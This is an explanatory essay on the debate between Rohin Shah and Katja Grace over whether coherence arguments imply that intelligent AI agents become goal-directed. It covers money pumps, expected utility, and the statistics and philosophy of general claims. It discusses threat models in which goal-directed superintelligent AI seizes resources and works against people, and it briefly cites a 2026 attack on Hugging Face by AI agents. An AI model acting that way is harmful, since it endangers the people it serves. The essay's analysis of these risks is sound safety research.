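# Whether All Intelligent Agents Become Goal-Directed, or Only Some Populations of Them

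## The dispute over whether intelligent agents come to pursue goals

A goal-directed agent consistently acts to make certain outcomes more likely across varied circumstances. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that any agent, whatever it was like to begin with, will come to pursue goals if it becomes intelligent enough. This claim matters to one common argument for worrying about advanced AI, which is that a very intelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would make long-term plans that work against people. That argument does not apply to a system without goals.

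The claim that intelligent agents come to pursue goals is about all such agents, but the usual evidence for it covers only those that already want something or are under some pressure that favours wanting things. This gap became clear in an exchange between two AI safety researchers. Rohin Shah wrote *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), and Katja Grace replied with *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Shah and Grace then discussed their differences in the comments and resolved most of the contradiction that their titles suggest.

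### Agents, goals and coherence

In this debate, an agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its history is the full sequence of its observations and actions so far. Its policy is the rule that gives its next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, after each history. For example, a thermostat is an agent whose policy is to turn the heat on below twenty degrees and off otherwise. A person is also an agent, though nobody could write down a person's policy.

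Two agents can behave identically in every situation that anyone has tried and still differ in whether they pursue a goal. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives the example of two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first reads the rules and searches possible continuations for the best move, while the second looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. They play the same moves in the ordinary game. If the rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program keeps completing lines and loses to almost anybody. Describing the searching program as "trying to win" therefore correctly predicts how it plays under the new rules. For Shah, an agent has a goal, roughly, if one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. He thought human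 well-being should count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he did not know how to draw the line formally.

An expected utility maximiser is a more exact notion: an agent that assigns fixed numerical values to outcomes and always chooses the option with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose an agent values an apple at 10, a pear at 6 and going without at 0. Offered a guaranteed pear or a coin toss between an apple and nothing, it takes the pear, because the coin toss is worth half of 10, which is 5. If the chance of the apple rises to 70 per cent, the gamble is worth 7, so the agent gambles.

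An agent is coherent when its preferences and beliefs fit the axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms require, among other things, that the agent can compare any two options and that, if it prefers apples to pears and pears to quinces, it also prefers apples to quinces. They also require its probabilities to be consistent with one another. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 60 per cent chance as well. It would then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics paper on training AI models to be consistent, sets out the general result, due originally to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti,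 that no Dutch book can be made against an agent exactly when its probabilities obey the standard rules of probability.

Coherence in this sense is a modest virtue. The same paper points out that a model's probabilities and utilities could be perfectly coherent and still be terrible. A coherent agent may be badly misinformed about the world, and the axioms allow it to want something pointless.

### The money pump

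The standard reason for an agent to care whether its preferences fit some axioms is that it will lose things it values if they do not. The simplest demonstration uses preferences that run in a circle. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page written mainly by Grace, describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It would rather have any fruit than none, and it will pay a small amount to swap a fruit for one it prefers. Suppose each swap costs one cent and the agent starts with an apple.

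| The agent holds | A trader offers, for one cent | Why the agent accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Quince | It prefers quince to apple | 1 cent |
| Quince | Pear | It prefers pear to quince | 2 cents |
| Pear | Apple | It prefers apple to pear | 3 cents |

The agent now holds an apple, as it did at the start, and has three cents less. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will make the same trades again, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost three dollars.

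The agent wants fruit and money buys fruit, so losing three cents leaves it worse off by its own standards. If it had refused every swap, it would still have both the apple and the money. Going round the circle is therefore a dominated strategy, which means that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences.

The example has many variants. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) uses pizza toppings. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherence theorems* borrows one from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a traveller with circular preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis. All of them support the coherence argument, the broader thesis that an agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies.

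That thesis is much broader than the fruit example, which shows a problem only for agents with circular preferences, one of several ways to break the axioms. The Arbital entry presents the money pump as a hint that a general theorem might be available. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that anyone has such a theorem, and blames vague writing on the subject for hiding its absence. The fruit example survives this criticism because it needs no theorem.

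The money-pump argument also counts against agents only if they really have those preferences among fruits. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped money out of her, but she would not be worried, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back. An observer who saw only the payments could not tell whether she was being exploited.

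### What Shah denied and what Grace defended

Shah disputed an inference drawn from the coherence argument. It holds that a superintelligent agent would not leave in place any incoherence that a human could spot and exploit, so people should expect it to be an expected utility maximiser, and that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah replied that any policy, even that of a robot that only twitches, maximises some utility function, so calling an agent an expected utility maximiser does not rule out any behaviour.

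Shah distinguished the claim that an agent's intelligence is enough to show that it has a goal from the claim that humans are likely to build agents with goals, and his post attacked only the first. He agreed "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build a brilliant machine that ignores everything it knows and twitches. But that is a fact about what people would build, so an argument that relies on it is no longer based on intelligence alone.

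In an early response, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) called Shah's argument "technically sound" but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace tried to identify that connection in a reply a little over a year later. Grace objected, first, that Shah had argued about logical implication, when people want to know what advanced AI will probably be like. Coherence can matter by making some behaviour more likely, even if it rules nothing out. Second, Grace objected that Shah had judged agents from the outside, when an agent whose behaviour looks excusable may have conflicting preferences that give it a reason to change.

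Shah answered that she had mistaken the view he was arguing against. He thought the argument for maximising expected utility worked if one assumes that an agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. He rejected the idea that principles of rationality could show that a superintelligent agent must care about anything at all. He wrote that it sounds almost obvious that this argument fails when it is put that way, but that he used to hear things that amounted to it "pretty frequently".

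In response Grace proposed a distinction that settled most of the matter. An agent weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, as an expected utility maximiser does. With weak goals and strong goals apart, the argument for goal-directed AI runs as follows:

1. There will be superintelligent machines.
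2. They will have weak goals.
3. Anything with weak goals has reason to reform itself into an expected utility maximiser, which means acquiring strong goals.
4. So there will be superintelligent machines with strong goals.

A creature that twitches because it has flickering urges toward different outcomes, some of which conflict, has weak goals. According to the third line, it is liable to turn into something that brings about some of those outcomes more systematically. The third line does not apply to a robot that twitches because someone has wired its motors to a random number generator, since the robot has no urges to sort out.

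Shah doubted the second step, from "intelligent" to "has weak goals". He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions in a specialised field, would not care about anything. He also found it at best questionable whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, cared about anything. On balance, he was still inclined to accept that superintelligent systems would care about things, but he thought this depended on how people built them and that no theorem could prove it.

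Grace had never meant to defend that step. She had assumed that coherence arguments applied only to the move from weak goals to strong ones, so when Shah denied that they led to goal-directed behaviour, she thought he was denying that move. For the second line, she only sketched an argument that the machines will do something, and that perhaps doing something is enough for weak goals. She added that "probably other arguments go in here".

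Grace was unsure how strong the pressure toward goal-directedness is. She thought it probably vanishes for agents with no goals at all, but she could not say whether it becomes substantial as soon as an agent is slightly goal-directed or stays weak until the agent is already highly goal-directed. Shah agreed with this description, including the uncertainty. When Grace wrote up the result for AI Impacts, the page claimed that there is some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goals, "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness", and Shah said it looked good to him.

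Part of the disagreement came from the word "imply", which Shah's title originally used where it now has "entail". Rob Bensinger, another commenter, pointed out that people usually use "imply" in a probabilistic sense, whereas Shah meant it in the logical sense. Read in the ordinary way, the old title contradicted what Grace wanted to assert.

### A mix of agents

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, was not satisfied with the agreement. He wrote under Grace's post that he did not know what the third line meant and doubted that anyone else did, though he did not think it false. He compared expected utility to the health points of computer game characters, who die when the number reaches zero. One could prove theorems about health points within a class of games, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but it does not follow that a real person has a number of health points.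 Ngo thought expected utility was just as loosely related to the goals of real agents. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a points system that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that points could be useful in triage, but he worried about someone trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible.

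The objection is a bigger problem for Grace's gradient than for anything Shah had said, because a gradient requires a quantity that agents can have more or less of, and no one in the exchange identified one. Shah needed only to show that a step was missing. Another commenter, A_Raybould, doubted that a single scale from weak to strong would work at all, because people pursue several goals that they cannot maximise all at once, and often settle for less than the maximum of each.

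In a comment on how the misunderstanding arose, Grace said she had understood Shah to be attacking an argument from "any kind of agent" to strong goals. She thought "any kind of agent" covers a mix of agents, and that the pressure will work on some of them but not others. She asked whether the argument should therefore still support "a partial/probabilistic move toward goal direction", but did not develop the idea.

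A hypothetical example shows how much the phrase leaves unspecified. Suppose, setting Ngo's worry aside, that each of a hundred agents has a score for goal-directedness between 0 and 1. Forty have no preferences and score 0, and sixty have weak goals and score 0.2. If the pressure raises the sixty to 0.7 and leaves the forty unchanged, the average rises from 0.12 to 0.42, though no agent scores 0.42. The average would be the same if every agent scored 0.42, or if forty-two were fully goal-directed and the other fifty-eight had no goals. The average also depends on the initial mix of agents. The same pressure would have raised it from only 0.02 to 0.07 if ten of the hundred had started with weak goals and the rest with none.

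Grace's suggestion raises two questions that she and Shah did not take up. The first is what a result that holds for agents that already have weak goals would imply about agents in general. The second is what it means to call the move toward goal-directedness partial: that every agent moves a short distance, that some agents move the whole distance, or that any given agent has some chance of moving at all.

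## Whether intelligence alone entails having a goal

The claim that intelligence alone is enough for an agent to have goals leaves no room for a mix of agents. The argument for it goes like this:

1. A superintelligent agent does not follow dominated strategies.
2. An agent that follows no dominated strategies maximises expected utility.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals.
4. Therefore every superintelligent agent pursues goals.

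If this argument worked, every sufficiently intelligent agent would already have goals, and there would be no need to ask which agents are under pressure to become goal-directed. Shah objected to the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals. The earlier steps are also doubtful, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, their best-known defender, listed several of their weaknesses himself.

### From avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

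In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky explained why a very capable agent should avoid dominated strategies. An agent that keeps paying for taxis and ending up where it started can stop without knowing any decision theory, as long as it notices that it is wasting money. If it doesn't, its programmers may notice, or a training process may give it lower scores. Yudkowsky inferred that strong and general optimisation will remove any wasteful mistake that a human could predict, since the agent could easily predict it too.

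Yudkowsky wrote "appear" because perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real machine. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a theorem is to be true, and later how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma may suggest a proof, so the agent may give a higher number the second time, even though two statements can never be more likely to be true together than either is alone. Yudkowsky claims only that people will not be able to predict any particular large lapse in coherence in advance.

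He also expected exceptions. There are so many possible designs for a mind that he thought, with high probability, some highly optimised ones would escape the argument. Engineers might also make a system powerful by running a fixed set of algorithms on a vast amount of hardware, and then prevent it from improving itself. In a companion entry, he gave a 75 per cent probability that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation.

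The next step, from avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, needs more than the example of the trader who pays to swap fruits in a circle. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds a case without circular preferences, the Allais paradox, which is a well-known finding about how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million.

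No expected utility maximiser has both preferences. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $1 million a utility of *m*, and winning $5 million a utility of *f*. Preferring a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million requires *m* to be greater than 0.9*f*. Preferring a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million requires 0.45*f* to be greater than 0.5*m*, or equivalently 0.9*f* to be greater than *m*, which contradicts the first requirement.

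To see how this costs money, suppose a coin toss decides whether a player gets nothing or plays for a prize. A switch sets the prize to either the certain million or the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and it starts on the million. Before the toss, she is choosing between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. She prefers the second, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If she wins the toss, moving the switch back would give her a million for certain, so she pays another penny to do that. She ends up with less money than if she had left the switch alone, whether she wins or loses the toss.

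Yudkowsky calls demonstrations like this intuitive arguments that a theorem should exist. As an actual theorem, he cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, under which any rule for acting on observations that isn't equivalent to Bayesian updating from some starting beliefs does worse than a rule that is. *There are no coherence theorems* still disputes the step, partly because an agent may have incomplete preferences. Shah's objection does not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

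### What Yudkowsky took for granted

Yudkowsky may never have held the universal claim. The longest example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* concerns Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about how many lives he saves. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would have saved three people, he misses a chance to save two more lives and keep $900,000. If he never misses such an improvement, he behaves as if he put a consistent price on a life, at least when each option costs little compared with his budget.

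The example assumes that Robert cares about saving lives. Yudkowsky says he has not proved by pure logic that Robert must want to save as many lives as possible. He also does not claim that Robert has a price for a life in mind, since Robert may think it wicked to set one and may simply rearrange the budget until he can save no more lives.

One reviewer of *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* thought Shah had attacked a claim Yudkowsky never made. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as saying that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximiser, which makes expected utility the right mathematics for describing such agents. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, another source of the worry, also starts from goals. Shah noted that it defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them.

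The conditional reading fits Yudkowsky's essay better. Shah replied that this hardly mattered, because readers came away believing the universal claim whether or not anyone had made it. He added that the correction would have helped him a couple of years earlier.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's claim that any policy maximises some utility function rests on a short formula:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

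Suppose a robot is wired to a random number generator that makes it either twitch or stay still each second. The first three numbers make it twitch, stay still and twitch again.

| Second | History so far | What the robot does | Utility of twitching | Utility of staying still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Twitches | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Twitch | Stays still | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Twitch, still | Twitches | 1 | 0 |

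The robot scores 3 out of 3, and any other course of action would have scored less, so by this measure it maximises its score perfectly.

The table treats the generator's output as fixed in advance. If the robot could either twitch or stay still after any history, one can give a 1 to every action that has some chance of happening. Both actions then score the same, so nothing the robot does counts as a mistake.

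A commenter who had co-written a paper using the same construction pointed out that the formula needs a small repair. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch every second for five seconds, but it stands on a table and two twitches in a row will tip it off, ending the run. If it follows its policy, it scores 2 before it falls. If it twitched only in the first, third and fifth seconds, it would score 3, so its actual policy is not the best one. The repair gives the agent 0 for everything after its first departure from the policy. The robot that skips twitches then scores 1, and the one that falls still scores 2. Shah accepted the point. He had been assuming an agent that runs forever, for which he thought either version works.

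Another commenter worried that a robot trying to twitch as much as possible would gather resources to protect itself from breaking down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine of that kind would be a threat, but this robot twitches without trying to do anything. If it breaks, it stops twitching, and some utility function gives the highest value to its breaking at that exact moment.

Shah later explained why the mathematics allows such an empty result. The theorem people usually cite for expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives a compact way to describe choices. Ten possible outcomes make 45 pairs to choose between. If the agent's preferences never run in a circle, a single ranking of the ten outcomes can replace those 45 choices. There are infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, but if the agent's choices among them obey the theorem's axioms, ten numbers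 are enough to work out every choice. The theorem doesn't limit which outcomes get high numbers, and any danger from AI depends on which ones do.

He also asked readers to imagine a deterministic world that an AI could predict perfectly. The AI would not need probabilities there, so the theorem would require only that if it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. Anyone who thinks the argument for danger still works in that world has to derive a catastrophe from this one rule.

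Shah saw no reason why a twitching robot could not be intelligent, which would make it a possible counterexample to a claim about all intelligent agents. The robot might contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, that has no effect on its motors. Someone who refuses to call this robot intelligent has probably made goals part of the definition of intelligence. The universal claim is then true by definition, but people might still be able to build equally useful machines that are not "intelligent" in that sense.

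### What a single counterexample shows

A claim of entailment allows no exceptions, so one possible exception refutes it, even if that exception is rare or doesn't actually exist. One deaf composer refutes the claim that composing requires hearing, but doesn't show how many composers are deaf. Similarly, the twitching robot shows that an agent can be intelligent and lack goals, but not whether such agents are rare.

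Shah's own views show that these questions are separate. He later wrote that he had come to think deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by rewarding them, was more likely to produce human-level AI, and so he expected powerful AI systems to be more goal-directed than he had before. But a year after publishing his argument, he still considered it sound. He said its purpose was to limit which arguments people can use to conclude that AI will have goals.

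A defender of the universal claim therefore has to show either that the robot does not maximise expected utility or that it could not exist.

### Restricting what an agent may value

One commenter thought that the construction fails if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment. Under this proposal, that state contains no record of what the agent did, so no utility function could reward the robot for each twitch as such.

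Restricting utility functions to snapshots does rule out some agents. If an agent trades around the circle of fruit, the last snapshot is the same as the first, except that the agent has three cents less. If the agent values money at all, no utility function over snapshots makes those trades its best choice.

But the robot is still a counterexample because, as Grace observed, a twitching creature could be indifferent between all outcomes. If every snapshot has the same value, twitching is as good as anything else, and the robot still maximises expected utility. A defender of the argument could rule out indifference too, but that would assume the agent cares about something, which the argument is supposed to establish.

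Restricting preferences to snapshots of the world also excludes ordinary goals. Someone who wants to run a marathon wants more than to be standing at the finish line with a medal, since they could get there by underground. Shah said that snapshots cannot capture everything people care about, and asked why anyone should assume that an AI system has preferences over them. If the reason is that people will want goal-directed machines, he already accepts the conclusion. He offered his construction only to show that the argument needs a reason like this.

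Another participant in the dispute suggested, as a compromise, grouping histories together whenever no optimising process in the world would favour one over another. Presumably nobody minds the order in which a robot randomly twitches, so no utility function over the groups could rank the order that actually occurred above the others. This blocks Shah's formula without excluding the marathon. However, it relies on facts about what people, evolution and training processes favour, so the argument no longer rests on intelligence alone.

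### Policies too large to build

The commenter who co-wrote the paper called Shah's thesis correct and highly valuable, but thought physical limits could restore much of the argument. A policy that picks an unrelated action after every history needs a table with an entry for each history. Suppose an agent receives one of ten possible observations every second. After a hundred seconds it could have seen any of 10^100 sequences, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody could build that table, so real agents have to follow shorter rules. The commenter expected this to favour agents that are coherent in a more ordinary sense, closer to caring about states of the world.

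Shah answered with the twitching robot again. A random number generator takes little compute and needs no table, and an agent that always picks the option whose name begins with A needs no table either. The size limit excludes nearly every policy that one could write down in principle, but it does not exclude these.

The commenter also compared an incoherent agent to one that seems to understand mathematics but thinks two and two make five. Such an agent would be harder to build than one that gets all its sums right. Shah agreed that an AI's beliefs would probably be consistent wherever people's beliefs are, but he thought this was quite different from having a goal, which a machine can lack even if it does arithmetic perfectly.

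By the end, the commenter wanted to say that real, general intelligence requires goal-directed behaviour, given the physical limits of the world, and suspected that the remaining disagreement was about how far an agent could depart from goal-directedness without performing worse. That disagreement is reasonable, but it is about performance, and an agent that performs worse is still possible.

### Goals as the most efficient description

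The connection Fernandez thought Shah had missed concerns prediction. On Fernandez's account, a system is goal-directed when the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser. Someone predicting a chess program's next move could work through its code by hand, but asking which move is most likely to win would usually work better.

The twitching robot fails this test. Two computer programs could predict its behaviour. One prints the word "twitch" repeatedly. The other models the whole universe, assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the robot's actual twitches bring about and 0 to everything else, and calculates from this that the robot will twitch. The second program is far longer and predicts no better. If the twitches followed an irregular pattern, the first program would have to be longer, but the second would also have to contain that pattern in its utility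 function.

Efficiency depends partly on who is predicting. Shah said that many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the machines want things, and asked whether they should worry about their laptops taking over the world. The reply in the thread was that goal-directedness is not meant to imply danger. A mouse has goals and is harmless, and a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser. Fernandez's other measure, the length of the shortest predicting program, depends less on who is predicting, because switching programming languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the system.

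His definition could help the universal argument if every intelligent system were easiest to predict as a maximiser. Fernandez thought that this, or something close to it, was true of *most* systems more intelligent than the person modelling them, but he left the argument for another post. Until someone makes that case, the definition distinguishes agents with goals from those without, but does not show that all intelligent agents have goals.

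### Preferences inside the agent

If an agent may care about any detail of its history, nobody can ever show that it is incoherent. A comment under Shah's post quotes a philosophy paper, *Rational preference*, on this point. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, and then Z over X. She may care that the Y she turned down was offered at a different time from the Y she later chose. The paper's remedy is to ask her whether she does.

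Grace objected to judging agents only from the outside, and compared two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. An agent's coherence likewise depends on its actual preferences, even if other preferences would also fit its behaviour and make it look coherent.

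This answers the objection that coherence is an empty idea, but it also means the argument no longer applies to every agent. If coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its preferences, an agent with no preferences cannot violate it.

Ngo's comparison of utility with health points was part of a longer complaint that the debate lacks an account of what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. A better estimate of how likely AI is to become such an agent would not provide one. Grace had suggested in a footnote that whether something counts as a preference depends on whether it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's criticism applies to it as well. Ngo was sympathetic to Grace's attempt, because he thought cognitive science could not yet offer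 anything better.

Another commenter, adamShimi, hoped to rescue the formalism by allowing only utility functions that make sense given how agents think. For example, a function that singles out one exact course of events does not look like a goal. Ngo answered that symbolic AI, the early attempt to build intelligence out of explicit rules and symbols, had mainly tried to match the concepts in a mind to mathematical structures, and that it "failed badly". He admitted the analogy was loose.

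Ngo's complaint shows that the universal argument uses "maximises expected utility" in two senses, neither of which supports both of its steps. In the first sense, an agent's choices fit some utility function. Theorems about choices could establish at most this, and the twitching robot is a maximiser in this sense without having a goal. In the second sense, the agent represents a utility function internally and uses it to choose. Shah himself expected agents of this second kind to be goal-directed most of the time, because a utility function that someone can write down explicitly has to be fairly simple, and simple ones tend to produce goals. But avoiding dominated strategies does not show that an agent contains such a function, just as Robert's budget does not show that he has a price in his head.

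### Reinforcement learning and the missing premise

The dispute resumed in 2026 with a comment under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. The commenter, who cited that July's attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, thought Shah's objection had entirely missed the original argument. An agent that gives up resources in circular trades will score worse in almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes. Natural selection also works against such behavior in animals, which is why most of them behave as if they had ranked desires. An agent with an infinite preference for histories that contain circular trades is conceivable, but training would eliminate that preference.

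According to the answer in the thread, the argument for dangerous AI has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the arguer has to supply. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes in this way will behave in frightening ways, such as seizing resources. Shah argued that the second part is no use without the first, since an agent could be perfectly competent at satisfying a desire to avoid all planning and act at random. Reinforcement learning is a good way to supply the first part, because people are training AI systems on tasks that reward results. But this is a fact about how people make AI, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

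Others in the discussion divided along similar lines. One called Shah's title false and misleading but his argument valid, because current training roughly aims at maximising reward, which is enough for the original conclusion. Another defended the title, arguing that coherence cannot establish that an agent has goals if it means doing well by the agent's own preferences, whatever they are. If coherence instead means being effective at bringing about future outcomes, goal-directedness does follow, but mainly because the definition already includes it.

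The argument from training is much stronger than the argument from intelligence, but it covers only agents that have gone through a process that scores outcomes. Such a process would select against only the circles that lower the score. Arbital makes the same exception for incoherences that do an agent no harm and so are not worth even a little computing power to remove. Training the robot with the random number generator in this way would replace its policy with one that scores better, rather than give the robot goals.

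The person who answered the 2026 comment had a "very strong default expectation" that powerful future AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But nobody has proved that they must, and the same person thought the possibility that they won't was quite important for technical AI safety work.

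## All, most, on average, or a tendency: what a general claim says and what supports it

Shah's twitching robot is a counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent has goals. But "intelligent agents become goal-directed" can mean only that most of them do, or that something pushes them that way, and the robot doesn't refute either of those claims. Rob Bensinger's point about the word "imply" is similar. In everyday English, dark clouds imply rain but don't entail it, since some pass over without raining.

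Grace's first objection to Shah was that an argument can change what people should expect without ruling anything out. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that a future machine will do nothing but twitch. After hearing about the pressures toward coherence, she might lower that to one in a million while still considering such a machine possible.

Even in the probabilistic sense, it matters which claim the argument makes likely. "Intelligent agents become goal-directed" contains neither "all" nor "most", so a speaker could mean any of six things by it.

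| What the speaker may mean | What would refute it | What finding a few goal-directed agents adds |
|---|---|---|
| Every intelligent agent becomes goal-directed | One agent that does not | Little, since the exceptions may be elsewhere |
| Most do | A count in which half or more do not | A good deal if they are a random sample of all intelligent agents, otherwise little |
| Their average goal-directedness rises | An average that stays level or falls | Little until someone measures the rest, whose losses could cancel the gain |
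| They typically do, as ducks lay eggs | This depends on the theory of such sentences, but exceptions alone are not enough | Sometimes enough support, even if they are a minority |
| Something pushes each of them that way, unless something else stops it | An agent that feels the push, meets no obstacle and does not move | Little without similar agents that lack the push |
| All agents under a certain pressure do | One agent under that pressure that does not | Some support, if they were under that pressure |

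### Thirty agents without an exception

Suppose a researcher draws thirty agents at random from a large population under some pressure, tests them, and finds all thirty goal-directed. The draw may still have missed some exceptions. If exceptions make up a share *q* of the population, the chance of missing them thirty times in a row is

(1 − q)^30.

When *q* is 10 per cent, this chance is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent, so a population with that many exceptions would rarely produce a sample with none. The chance reaches 5 per cent when *q* is about 9.5 per cent. The researcher can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that exceptions make up no more than about 10 per cent of this population. The 95 per cent confidence means that, whatever the true share of exceptions, a bound calculated this way falls below it in at most one sample in twenty.

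The sample strongly supports the claim that most agents under this pressure become goal-directed, but gives much weaker support to the claim that all of them do. If one agent in a hundred were an exception, a sample of thirty would still contain no exceptions about 74 per cent of the time. Lowering the upper bound on the exception rate to 1 per cent would require testing about 300 agents without finding an exception, and only a test of the whole population could lower it to zero.

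We can't infer anything from the thirty agents about agents outside the population they came from. Suppose the pressure acts on a fifth of all intelligent agents, and at least 90 per cent of that fifth are goal-directed. The share among all intelligent agents could then be as low as 18 per cent, if none of the others are goal-directed, or as high as 100 per cent, if all of them are. If we tested another thousand agents from the same fifth and again found no exceptions, the lower figure would rise to almost 20 per cent, but the upper figure would still be 100 per cent.

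To narrow that range, the researcher needs a further premise, for instance that the other agents share whatever made the thirty goal-directed. If the pressure made the thirty goal-directed, this premise is false. The researcher also needs a basis for the figure of a fifth, which is hard to find when the population includes agents that nobody has built.

Real samples are rarely random. Thirty language models from three companies, many developed from the same few base models, would be closer to a handful of independent draws than to thirty.

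The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* that once an observer has ruled out mistakes and coincidence, more cases of the same kind add nothing. He complained that most people let the number of cases decide how sure they are. He thought a single case that lacks a circumstance all the others share is worth more than any number of them. By that standard, a researcher would learn more from an intelligent agent that never went through reward training than from a thirty-first agent that did. The thirty-first would slightly lower the bound on exceptions among agents like itself, but it would not help to show what made them goal-directed.

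Mill worried about this because one effect can have several causes. If two great philosophers had only one thing in common in their upbringing, it would not follow that this made them great, since each might owe their greatness to something different. Similarly, people are intelligent and pursue goals, and the same is arguably true of some trained AI systems. This doesn't show that intelligence causes goal pursuit, because natural selection may have produced the goals in people and reward training may have produced them in the AI systems.

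Mill's remedy was to compare two cases that differ in a single circumstance. A researcher could test whether reward training produces goals by giving it to only some copies of one model. It is harder to test whether intelligence produces goals, because she would have to vary the intelligence and keep the training the same.

### Ducks, ticks and intelligent agents

Linguists call a sentence such as "ducks lay eggs" a generic. It generalises about a kind of thing without indicating how many of its members fit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out, "ravens are black" does not answer the question "how many ravens are black?" "Intelligent agents become goal-directed" has the same form.

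The number of cases that fit a generic does not settle whether it is true. People accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although only mature females lay eggs and so more ducks are female than lay eggs. They also accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true of about one tick in a hundred, but reject "humans are right-handed", which is true of more than nine people in ten. A generic about intelligent agents could therefore be true even if most of them are exceptions, or false even if few are. What would refute it depends on what generics mean, which philosophers and linguists dispute.

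On theories that appeal to what is normal, "dogs have four legs" is true because even a three-legged dog would have had four if things had gone normally for it. Likewise, an intelligent agent without goals might be one for which something went wrong. But although people have a fair idea of how a dog normally develops, it is unclear what "normal" would mean for machines that engineers could build in many different ways. These theories also have trouble explaining why people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", since carrying the virus is not normal for a mosquito.

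The linguist Ariel Cohen uses probabilities instead. On what he calls the absolute reading, "tigers are striped" is true because a tiger picked at random is more likely than not to have stripes. On the relative reading, the sentence about mosquitoes is true because a random mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than some other random insect. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes a similar comparison that comes in degrees. It measures how assertable "Gs are f" is by taking the probability of *f* among the Gs and subtracting its probability among the alternatives to G. If 30 per cent of intelligent agents and 5 per cent of simpler ones were goal-directed, the result would be 0.25. "Intelligent agents are goal-directed" would then be assertable to some degree, even though 70 per cent of them were not.

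Cohen adds that the probability has to hold in every obvious subgroup. Most bees are sterile, but "bees are sterile" is false because queens are not. Shah thought that superintelligent expert systems might not care about anything. If such systems lacked goals and counted as an obvious subgroup, "intelligent agents are goal-directed" would be false on the absolute reading, even if nearly all other intelligent agents had goals. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment in which adults readily accepted generics about a property that only one subgroup had.

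The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie thinks the answer is partly psychological. She proposes that people accept a generic about a small minority if the property is dangerous, as with ticks that carry disease, or characteristic of the kind, as with ducks that lay eggs. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* gives an evolutionary reason, which is that failing to avoid something harmful is worse than avoiding something harmless. Leslie also suggests that it matters whether the exceptions merely lack the property, as uninfected ticks do, or have a different one instead, as hardbacks do in the case of "books are paperbacks".

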